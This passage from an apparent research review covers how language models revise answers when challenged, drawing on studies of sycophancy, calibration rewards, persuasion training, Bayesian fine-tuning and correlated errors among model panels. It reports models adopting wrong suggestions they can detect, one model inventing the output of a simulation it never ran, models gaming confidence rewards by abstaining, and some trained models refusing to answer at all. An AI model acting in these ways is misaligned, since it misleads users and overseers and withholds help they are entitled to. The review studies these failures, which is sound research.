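On one group of problems, models were right 76.3% of the time alone and 22.4% of the time after seeing a near miss. If a right suggestion raised their accuracy to 95%, a source whose wrong suggestions were all near misses would have to be right more than 74% of the time to help on average. On the hard problems, even a source that always gave near misses would help. A Bayesian reader who knew the source's reliability would never lose accuracy on average by listening to it.

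A low power also makes the order of messages matter. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and it hears from two sources that are each 80% accurate, one supporting the answer and one opposing it. A Bayesian reader would stay at 90%, because the two messages cancel out. With w = 0.4, the model ends at 77% if the supporting message comes last and 38% if the opposing one does, because each new message reduces the weight of all earlier evidence. The models did give later messages more weight, although most of them shrank the earlier evidence less than the formula predicts.

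The wording of a suggested answer also affects whether a model adopts it. All nine models were more likely to adopt a wrong number when it was introduced with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is". The median difference was about 18 percentage points. Anyone can type "my calculator showed", so the phrase gives the model no evidence that the user consulted a calculator.

### Rejecting an answer and then using it

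A model could avoid adopting a wrong answer by checking it first. To test this, Kawada and Kellis measured, in separate trials, how well the model solved a problem alone, judged whether a proposed answer was valid, and solved the problem after someone had proposed that answer.

The gap was widest in logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the list. When the models could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions, and the other, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected 73%. Yet when someone proposed the same solutions as answers, the models adopted 93 to 100% of those they had rejected, including all of them in the case of Qwen3 32B, which had rejected every invalid solution.

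The models may have adopted the answer without checking it, so this doesn't show that they noticed the error and ignored it. The rejection came from a separate trial, and the models had no record of it when they answered. Asked for a one-word verdict with no working, ten of the twelve models could not tell valid solutions from invalid ones better than chance. Many also had no better answer of their own. Ministral 3B, for instance, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles alone.

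Results from physics and biology problems support this explanation. Ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens before answering, although they could have used 4,096. Gemma 4 31B often wrote more. It adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once. When it could write out its working first, it adopted 45% in the third of its replies with the least working and 21% in the third with the most. This fits Hussain and Nielbo's finding that reasoning first helps in subjects where a model can derive the answer.

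The gap is also only partial in some subjects. On arithmetic, suggestions that a model judged more likely to be valid usually influenced its answer more, even when it had found them equally plausible beforehand.

### Following a suggestion through the layers

Researchers have to look at a model's internal computation to find out whether it can detect an error and still not act on it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

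The logit lens applies a model's final step to an earlier layer's activations, which shows which answer would rank first if the model stopped there. Showing Llama 3.1 8B its usual wrong answer put that answer first on 98% of the arithmetic problems, up from 48%. The suggestion mainly strengthened the wrong answer and weakened the right one only a little. On a logarithmic scale, the wrong answer's rank rose about nine times as much as the right answer's fell.

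Kawada and Kellis then used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. They took activations from a run with a different suggestion and inserted them either at the suggested number or at the answer position, where the model is about to answer. In early layers, only patching the suggested number had much effect. The answer position became more important at about layer 25 of 32 in Llama and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, roughly four-fifths of the way through both models. Patching the answer position changed Llama's preferred answer on at most 19% of problems, so no single layer at that position holds the whole decision.

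Another technique, attention knockout, stops later tokens from attending to a chosen earlier one. In seven models, blocking attention to the suggested number across a band of middle and late layers removed 39 to 71% of its influence. When the prompt presented the same number as the answer to a different problem, Llama's rate of adopting it fell from 86% to 33%, so the models weren't just copying any number in the prompt.

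The best evidence that a model can represent an error without using it comes from steering, the technique that Hu tried against conformity. The last digit of a sum or product is quick to check, and 138 fails this check in the opening example. A simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a suggestion passed, slightly better in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 4 E4B. Steering with the pattern that marks a passed check raised Gemma's adoption rate from 37% to 53% but had no effect on Llama, so Llama's answers did not depend on the result of the check even though the model encoded it.

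A model's comments on a suggestion can also be a poor guide to why it adopted the suggestion. In 60 problems, Kawada and Kellis split Llama's activations into the part most closely tied to words it could write and the rest. Replacing the first part left adoption at 47%, while replacing the rest cut it to zero. After the rest was replaced, Llama's verdict on the suggestion followed its new answer, and the number of cases in which it called the suggestion correct fell from 29 of 60 to none. The sharp difference between the two parts depends on how the activations are divided, since a different method put much of the effect in both.

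### Does a model act on its own confidence?

The Bayesian benchmark assumes that a model's confidence helps determine what it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that a model could decline to answer. It first measured confidence without offering that option. This confidence was a much better predictor of which questions GPT-4o would decline than the difficulty or topic of the question. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same general pattern.

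To test for cause and effect, they steered Gemma 3 27B with the difference between its average activations on confident and unconfident answers. Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% when they lowered its confidence by the largest amount tested, and 7.0% when they raised it by the same amount. Gemma answered more questions at the higher setting, but 53.7% of its answers were correct, compared with 59.2% at the lower setting.

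Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this effect to a change in confidence and a quarter to a change in how much confidence the model required. This split is less certain than the effect itself, because they defined a confident answer partly by how much more probable it was than declining. The steering pattern may therefore also directly affect the model's tendency to answer.

A model seems to form its stated confidence before anyone asks for it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) copied activations from the token just after a low-confidence answer to the same position after a high-confidence answer. The model then reported lower confidence, although the question and answer in its prompt hadn't changed. By blocking attention, they found that Gemma 3 27B gathers information about its confidence from the answer, stores it at the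 next token and retrieves it when asked.

This suggests that a model's stated confidence might not change after a good objection because the model reads back an estimate it stored before the objection arrived. Neither study tested this, because neither challenged the model's answers. The activations also revealed little hidden knowledge. In the study of declined questions, Gemma's activations just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than its token confidence. Hu's limit on filters for harmful revisions may therefore still apply to filters that read a model's internal state.

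### Does the model register that the user is wrong?

There may be more knowledge to find inside a model when the questions are easier. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It ranked each model's attention heads twice, first by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Typically, about two-thirds of the top heads were on both lists. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81% but left its accuracy at judging facts unchanged, at about 70%.

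Pandey concludes that models register the error and agree anyway, but the experiment shows only that these heads help a model resist a false claim. The signal is an average over many prompts, and Gemma resisted the user in most of them, so the signal could be weak or missing when Gemma agreed. If the heads carried the model's knowledge that a claim was false, silencing them should also have made the model worse at judging facts.

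Later training seems to change how a model uses this signal. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B share the same original training, but the older model agreed with 39% of false claims and the newer one with 3.5%. Most of the shared heads were still present in the newer model. Removing the pattern associated with wrong opinions raised agreement by 27 percentage points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one, which is consistent with the newer model relying on it more.

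In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters medical questions with wrong hints from people of varying expertise. They report that a late layer erases the right answer, and does so more thoroughly when the person has more authority. This conflicts with the arithmetic results, where the right answer weakened only slightly, even though both studies used Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between medicine and arithmetic may matter. "Erased" may also be too strong, because letting the models reason recovered some of the right answers.

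The logit lens, which Joswin and colleagues used along with trained classifiers, can also miss information that is not yet in the form of an answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found such a case in Llama 3.1 8B. The logit lens showed no effect of a user's opinion until after layer 16, but patching showed that the opinion had already reached the final token by about layer 12 and later steered the model towards the wrong option. Earlier work, such as *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), had placed the shift in late layers. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) likewise found that the late heads mostly copy whichever option they attend to, and that persuasion works mainly by redirecting their attention.

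Chen and colleagues also found that models process an expression of doubt differently from a named wrong answer. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the other heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This could help explain why some chatbots resist a wrong suggestion but give way to vague doubt, though the study covered only three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

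Models of similar size can represent agreement differently. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B represents agreement on facts and agreement on opinions in much the same way, while Llama 3.1 8B represents them more distinctly.

### Do good and bad revisions use the same machinery?

Researchers can't inspect the internals of the newest commercial models, but they can test whether deference to users differs from deference to other sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) put questions to GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, along with a wrong answer endorsed by various sources. The models followed experts, reference works and tools more often than they followed the user. Telling the models that the user would see the reply, rather than only a private grader, made little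 difference.

So the models don't seem to be agreeing just to please whoever is reading. Preference training could still be a cause, since a habit learned from people's approval could persist when nobody is there to approve.

The models that deferred least to users also made the least use of more reliable sources. In a test where half the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A test that measured only sycophancy would rank Opus 5 far ahead of Sonnet 5, even though Opus 5 also passed up many useful corrections.

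Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found the 1,000 weights in each model that contributed most to giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and tools.

Chen and colleagues greatly reduced Llama 3.1 8B's deference to users' opinions by turning off a few attention heads in its early layers, with little loss of accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. But they tested only wrong opinions, so the change might also have made the model ignore users who were right.

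But the overlap is only partial. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using reliable sources in place of users, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. When they repeated the original search with different examples, 70 to 85% matched. Deferring to users may therefore rely partly on different weights from deferring to reliable sources, so it may be possible to reduce bad revisions without losing as many good ones.

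## Can models be trained to revise only when the criticism is good?

Models can be trained to do this to some extent. Prompts that urge independence mostly make a model reject good corrections along with bad ones, but training has worked better. In a 2024 experiment, Llama 3.1 70B learned to keep more of its right answers under pressure and to accept more corrections, though it may have relied on its own knowledge rather than judging the arguments. Other researchers have rewarded models for reporting their confidence accurately, or trained them to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. Both methods improve skills that good revision depends on, but their main tests didn't mix sound and unsound criticism.

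### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores the confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model works through a question, answers it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score for that one answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

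If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The squared difference between q and p is zero only when they are equal, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Suppose A is 70% likely to be right and B is 30% likely. Answering A with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, answering A with 99% confidence earns 0.41, and answering B with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

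Some other penalties for inaccurate confidence would encourage deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, a model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would score higher by writing nonsense and giving it 0% confidence. The Brier version avoids this because a model that gives its best answer and its true confidence never scores below zero on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

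| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The AUROC matters most for weighing disagreement. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it couldn't have helped the model decide which answers to defend. After training with the penalty, it could have helped, even on new kinds of questions. Prompting achieved much less. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

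The model remained poorly calibrated on the other question sets, with an ECE of 0.21, and sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. The main experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model and didn't test how it responds when someone challenges its answers.

Later papers describe practical problems with rewards of this kind. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it states during training. If it states 95% or more in every attempt at a question, it gets no signal that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

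The reward also does little to encourage progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the average reward in ordinary training, but less than 0.01 with this reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that a right answer given with 0% confidence earns the same as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence. It proposes instead a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

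*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared a range of rewards. Those that favoured underconfidence generally improved calibration, but accuracy stayed the same or fell, and in some runs models gained reward by abstaining more often. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* offers an explanation by proving that, under certain assumptions, the change that most improves an overconfident model's accuracy worsens its calibration. This is compatible with the proof above because the earlier one concerns where training should end, not how easily a model gets there. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve calibration further by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

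### Is calibration enough?

A calibrated model starts with the right level of confidence but can still change it too much. Gemma 3 12B did this in the latitude experiment, even though the researchers had rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test, a model saw some of a patient's measurements and gave a probability of diabetes. It then saw the remaining measurements and gave a new probability. The researchers also asked the model how likely those remaining measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the new probability should have been.

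Better calibrated models came closer to the Bayesian answer (rank correlation 0.96). But even the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, was typically off by about 24 percentage points. Six of the seven models gave probabilities that predicted the diagnosis worse after all the measurements than after only some of them.

The correlation is striking, but it comes from seven models on one task. The test also used token probabilities from one-letter answers, which the models gave without any reasoning. Extreme probabilities would hurt both calibration and agreement with Bayes' rule, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other.

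In another test, the researchers challenged the models' answers and checked whether the models gave up low-confidence answers more readily than high-confidence ones. Calibration predicted this much less well. The correlation was 0.16 when the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, and 0.45 when they measured it by how often a model repeated its answer over 100 attempts, which they did only for the three open models. On obscure factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to abandon an answer when its token confidence was higher.

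With so few models, a weak correlation doesn't prove that calibration is irrelevant. But a model's confidence can help predict whether its answer is right, and the model can still fail to use it when challenged. To find out whether calibration helps, researchers would need to train a model to be better calibrated and compare its revisions before and after.

Calibration can also break down when a model reads something that contradicts it. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models trivia questions with misleading evidence. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, but its average confidence fell only from 83% to 80%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.035 to 0.211. GPT-4o's ECE barely changed, from 0.037 to 0.048, though it was given only 200 questions. The evidence in this condition was always misleading, so even a sensible reader who usually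 trusts such material would have become overconfident.

### Practising on good and bad arguments

A more direct approach is to train a model on disagreements. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies, some trying to persuade and others inclined to accept or resist persuasion. The other model replied to each one, so each question produced a tree of possible conversations.

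A program scored each reply by whether its answer was right and by how many right answers followed it further down the tree. Suppose one model has correctly named Shirley Bassey and the other proposes Paul McCartney. A reply that keeps Bassey as the answer scores well if the conversation stays on the right answer. If the first model had named McCartney and the other had proposed Bassey, a reply that accepted the correction would score well. The researchers paired replies that differed in their answers and scores, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply. They balanced the pairs so that accepting the other model's answer was the better reply as often as resisting it.

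For comparison, they also trained some models only to resist and others only to accept. They tested the models on new conversations, half of which called for keeping a right answer and half for accepting a correction. The last column gives d-prime, which is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
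| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 1.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | −0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 0.31 |

Balanced training raised d-prime in all three models, so it did more than make them less willing to revise. Mistral accepted slightly fewer corrections afterwards, but its resistance rose by more than four points for each point of acceptance it lost. Prompts such as Reflection lowered acceptance more than they raised resistance.

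A test of resistance alone would have missed this. On a separate test of resistance to misinformation, the 70B model adopted false claims less often after resist-only training (15%) than after balanced training (23%). Some resist-only models had learned to refuse to answer questions at all.

It is less clear that the balanced models learned to judge arguments. The 70B model averaged 74.6% over the two halves of the test, and got about 73% of trivia questions right with no discussion. A model that ignored the conversation and answered from its own knowledge might have done about as well, although the test questions could have been harder than average.

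An analysis of the trained 8B model supports the same conclusion. The probabilities it gave to the two competing answers were enough on their own to predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that the model learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. That protects it from confident nonsense, but doesn't help when it finds the wrong answer more plausible, which is when a good argument would be most useful.

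They also tested the method with a real peer, pairing the 70B model with an untrained Llama 3.1 8B. On trivia questions, balanced training raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%, mainly because the weaker model no longer lowered the stronger one's accuracy. The benefit carried over to StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions that wasn't used in training. Before training, pairs averaged 78.5% when the smaller model answered first and 73.2% when the larger one did. After training, the averages were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively.

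### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Models can also learn to update their beliefs well by training on good examples. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. The user then says which flight they wanted, and the model tries again with new flights, for five rounds. A separate program solves the same task by Bayes' rule, keeping a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences and updating them all after every choice.

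The researchers trained some models on the flights users wanted and others on the program's guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the fifth round. The program itself reached 81%, and random guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
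| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the program's guesses than from right answers. When a user picks a short, expensive, nonstop flight, the model can't yet know whether they care about duration, stops or both, but the right answer in the next round depends on it. The program's guess depends only on what the user has already revealed, so a model can learn the rule behind it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that imitating such guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain while it has little evidence.

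The skill carried over to other tasks. Without further training, the Bayesian version of Gemma reached 66% on hotel recommendations and 73% on web shopping, compared with 53% and 61% for the version trained on right answers. The Bayesian versions also did better with choices made by 500 human participants. The researchers didn't train any model with more than 9 billion parameters.

However, a user who says "I prefer Flight 2" is the authority on that preference, so the model has little reason to doubt the correction. In a factual dispute, the model would also have to judge whether the other party is reliable. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to update on good evidence, but it doesn't test whether they can reject bad evidence.

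In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trained models work as Bayes' rule prescribes. Gemma 2 9B chose the same flight as the Bayesian program 84% of the time after Bayesian training and 69% after training on right answers. The researchers then inserted a pattern into the model's activations that stood for a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, and checked whether its recommendations changed when they should and stayed the same otherwise. The model scored 77% on this test after Bayesian training and 52%, about chance level, after training on right answers.

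Bayesian training seems to strengthen the link between what a model encodes about a user and what it recommends. This is encouraging because Llama 3.1 8B could encode that a suggestion contained an arithmetic error without using that information. The link is still partial, though, and Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Their study used small models and the same flight task, so it doesn't extend the method to disputes.

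The choice of teacher matters too, because a model can imitate its teacher closely and still learn to update badly. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models on tasks that required choosing informative questions, using either Bayesian programs or Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher. The models taught by Llama matched their teacher most closely, but only because Llama was the most predictable teacher. Llama chose the most informative question 30% of the time on one task and 0.2% on the other.

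Newer models may not need this training when the probabilities are given. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models had to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, and the prompt stated how likely each result was for each protein. Without reasoning, open models from 2026 did much worse than an exact Bayesian program, but with reasoning they calculated nearly exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as the program did. When the calculation was too hard to do without running code, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of a simulation it hadn't run. Once it had a tool for running code, it ran a real simulation and got close to the right probabilities.

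In an ordinary disagreement, nobody supplies those probabilities, so a model has to estimate how reliable the other party is and whether they both tend to make the same errors. Arithmetic may no longer be the main obstacle for reasoning models, but the protein test doesn't show that they can make those estimates.

### What a critique adds

A critique can give the model a specific step to check, unlike a different answer offered without explanation. If a model calculates 4 × 28 + 15 as 137, a peer can point out that 4 × 28 is 112, not 122.

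The check can matter more than the disagreement. In the first section's two-option example, an objection from a critic with 70% accuracy should lower a model's confidence from 80% to 63%. Now suppose that the model checks the step the critic named, and that such checks find a fault in 90% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. If the check finds a fault, confidence should fall to 22%. If it doesn't, confidence should rise to 94%, higher than before the objection, because the answer has survived a test. (This assumes that the check and the critic make independent errors.)

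In a solo technical report, jbarnes850 tested small open models on sound and unsound critiques but didn't train them. As noted earlier, a model could score well just by being less sure of its wrong answers, and one comparison in the report helps with this problem. The same model had a d-prime of 1.2 with real critiques but 0.3 when every critique of those answers used the same reasoning and only the answer letter changed. The content of the critiques therefore seems to account for most of the higher score.

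The models were better at telling good criticism from bad when they could check the reasoning. Qwen3.5 9B had a d-prime of 2.29 on science questions and 1.35 on commonsense ones, while the 2B version scored about 0.9 on both. The 9B model also made better use of its confidence. When the criticism was unsound, it gave up 22% of the right answers it had been more confident in and 51% of the others. The smallest model tested, with 0.8 billion parameters, gave up just over 80% of both groups.

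This ability was fragile. In a later test, jbarnes850 left the critiques unchanged but added a panel of seven reviewers who voted on whether the model should change its answer. When the panel voted five to two for the wrong choice, Qwen3.5 9B's d-prime fell from 1.53 to −0.10, so the model could no longer tell sound criticism from unsound. D-prime fell from 1.22 to 0.33 for Qwen3.6 35B, and from 1.48 to 0.60 for Gemma 4 26B. Giving the panel some weight was reasonable, since the models could not know that it was always wrong in this condition. But the critiques still contained errors that the models had detected without the panel. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and might do better with them on.

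An attempt to use steering to make a model better at telling good criticism from bad was inconclusive. In a test on about 20 cases, the best targeted change to the model's activations raised d-prime, a measure of that ability, by 0.57, but a random change at the same layer raised it by 3.85. A higher d-prime is weak evidence that targeted steering works unless it is compared with the effect of a random change.

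The confidence reward could in principle train models to use critiques. Damani and colleagues applied it to first answers, but their proof also covers an answer given after an objection. Then p is the chance that the answer is right given everything the model has read, including the critique. A model would get the most reward by checking the critique, choosing the answer now most likely to be right and stating its updated confidence. It would get no extra reward simply for keeping its answer or deferring to the critic.

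The result would depend on what share of the objections used in training were sound. Suppose one kind of critique is three times as common among sound objections as among unsound ones. If half of all objections are sound, a critique of this kind has a 75% chance of being sound. If only a fifth are, the chance is 43%. A model trained on an even mix, like the one in the persuasion experiment, would accept the critique in both cases, even though it is probably unsound in the second. Training would therefore need to vary the share of sound objections and give the model some clue to how reliable each critic is.

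## How much is agreement among models worth, and can a fixed rule weigh it better?

Someone who can't retrain a model can still put a question to several models and combine their answers with a rule applied outside the models. No model is shown the others' answers, so none can change its answer to match. But the models often make the same mistakes, and in one study nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones would. Rules that weigh votes by reliability often beat a plain majority vote. The best single model usually does as well as these rules or better, though identifying it requires some questions with known answers.

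### Why nine votes can be worth two

Averaging cancels errors only if they are independent. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and call the variance of one score σ². The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. If every pair of voters has an error correlation of r, the variance is instead

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of m independent voters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

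m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula given earlier for three debaters is the n = 3 case. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so a panel with r = 0.44 is never worth more than about 2.3 votes.

That value of r comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot replies, the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 votes. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, r was 0.39 and the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Ten human annotators were worth about 5.8 votes on the same items. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answer was the one most of 100 annotators had chosen.

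All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Counting the nine models as 2.18 effective votes gives a much closer estimate, about 8%. This assumes that each judge is right 68% of the time, roughly the models' average, and that a mistaken judge is equally likely to pick either wrong option. The match may be partly luck, since the formula for the effective number of votes describes how much averaging reduces noise and doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a vote.

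### Do the newest models share their mistakes?

Language models seem to share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three averaged 92% correct, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Using models from different companies didn't help much. Among six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

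Mistakes in the benchmark could produce much of this correlation. Suppose 4% of the official choices are wrong, and each judge makes independent mistakes on 5% of the pairs. The scoring will then usually count all the judges as wrong on the mislabelled pairs, which alone would give a correlation of about 0.40 and an apparent accuracy of 91%. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but such errors matter much more for judges that are rarely wrong. On a second test, of safe replies, the three models had a correlation of 0.60 and an accuracy of 71%. A few wrong labels can't explain those results, although people often disagree about safety too.

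Leading models' errors were barely correlated with those of small open models (0.07). Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes on RewardBench, from 1.88 to 3.83. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. Independent voters help only if they aren't too much weaker than the others.

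Models also share errors on other kinds of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

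Models can also agree because they read the material in the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what had gone wrong for students in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, pairs of models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The human standard was uncertain too, since the two raters scored only about 0.59 with each other before they settled their differences.

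Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which older OpenAI models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA's science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Across all the models and question sets, the rank correlation between consistency and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so consistency is weak evidence of correctness. Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both missed 14 of the shared questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. The official answers to some of those questions may be wrong.

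### How often do leading models disagree?

Models can share many errors and still disagree often. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) asked five models with web search to rate claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking service that Jordanov runs. The models chose from five verdicts, ranging from "True" to "False". They were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. (Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on 142 claims where Fable 5 gave no usable answer.)

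The five models disagreed on 63% of 997 claims. Most disagreements were small, such as "True" against "Mostly True". On 23% of all claims, two verdicts were at least two steps apart, and on 3% one model gave "True" while another gave "False". Two models gave the same verdict on 49% to 76% of the claims, depending on the pair.

Stated confidence was little help in spotting individual disagreements, because the models rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of their answers. It was more useful for the panel as a whole, which agreed more often when every model was confident. The study has no answer key, so it can't measure accuracy. When two verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, but agreement on the other 37% of claims doesn't show that the models were right.

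### The same correlation can hide different panels

The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how accurate their majority vote is. For example, two panels of three models might each answer 100 two-option questions. Every model is right on 50, and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both panels.

| Panel | How the errors fall | Majority vote is right on | At least one model is right on |
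|---|---|---|---|
| First | All three right on 25 questions, exactly two wrong on 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Second | All three wrong on 25 questions, exactly one wrong on 75 | 75 | 75 |

The last column is a ceiling for any rule that picks one of the models' answers. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't determine this ceiling, and measures it for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 were wrong together on 5.2% of the questions. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The gap is based on only 17 questions, so its size is uncertain.

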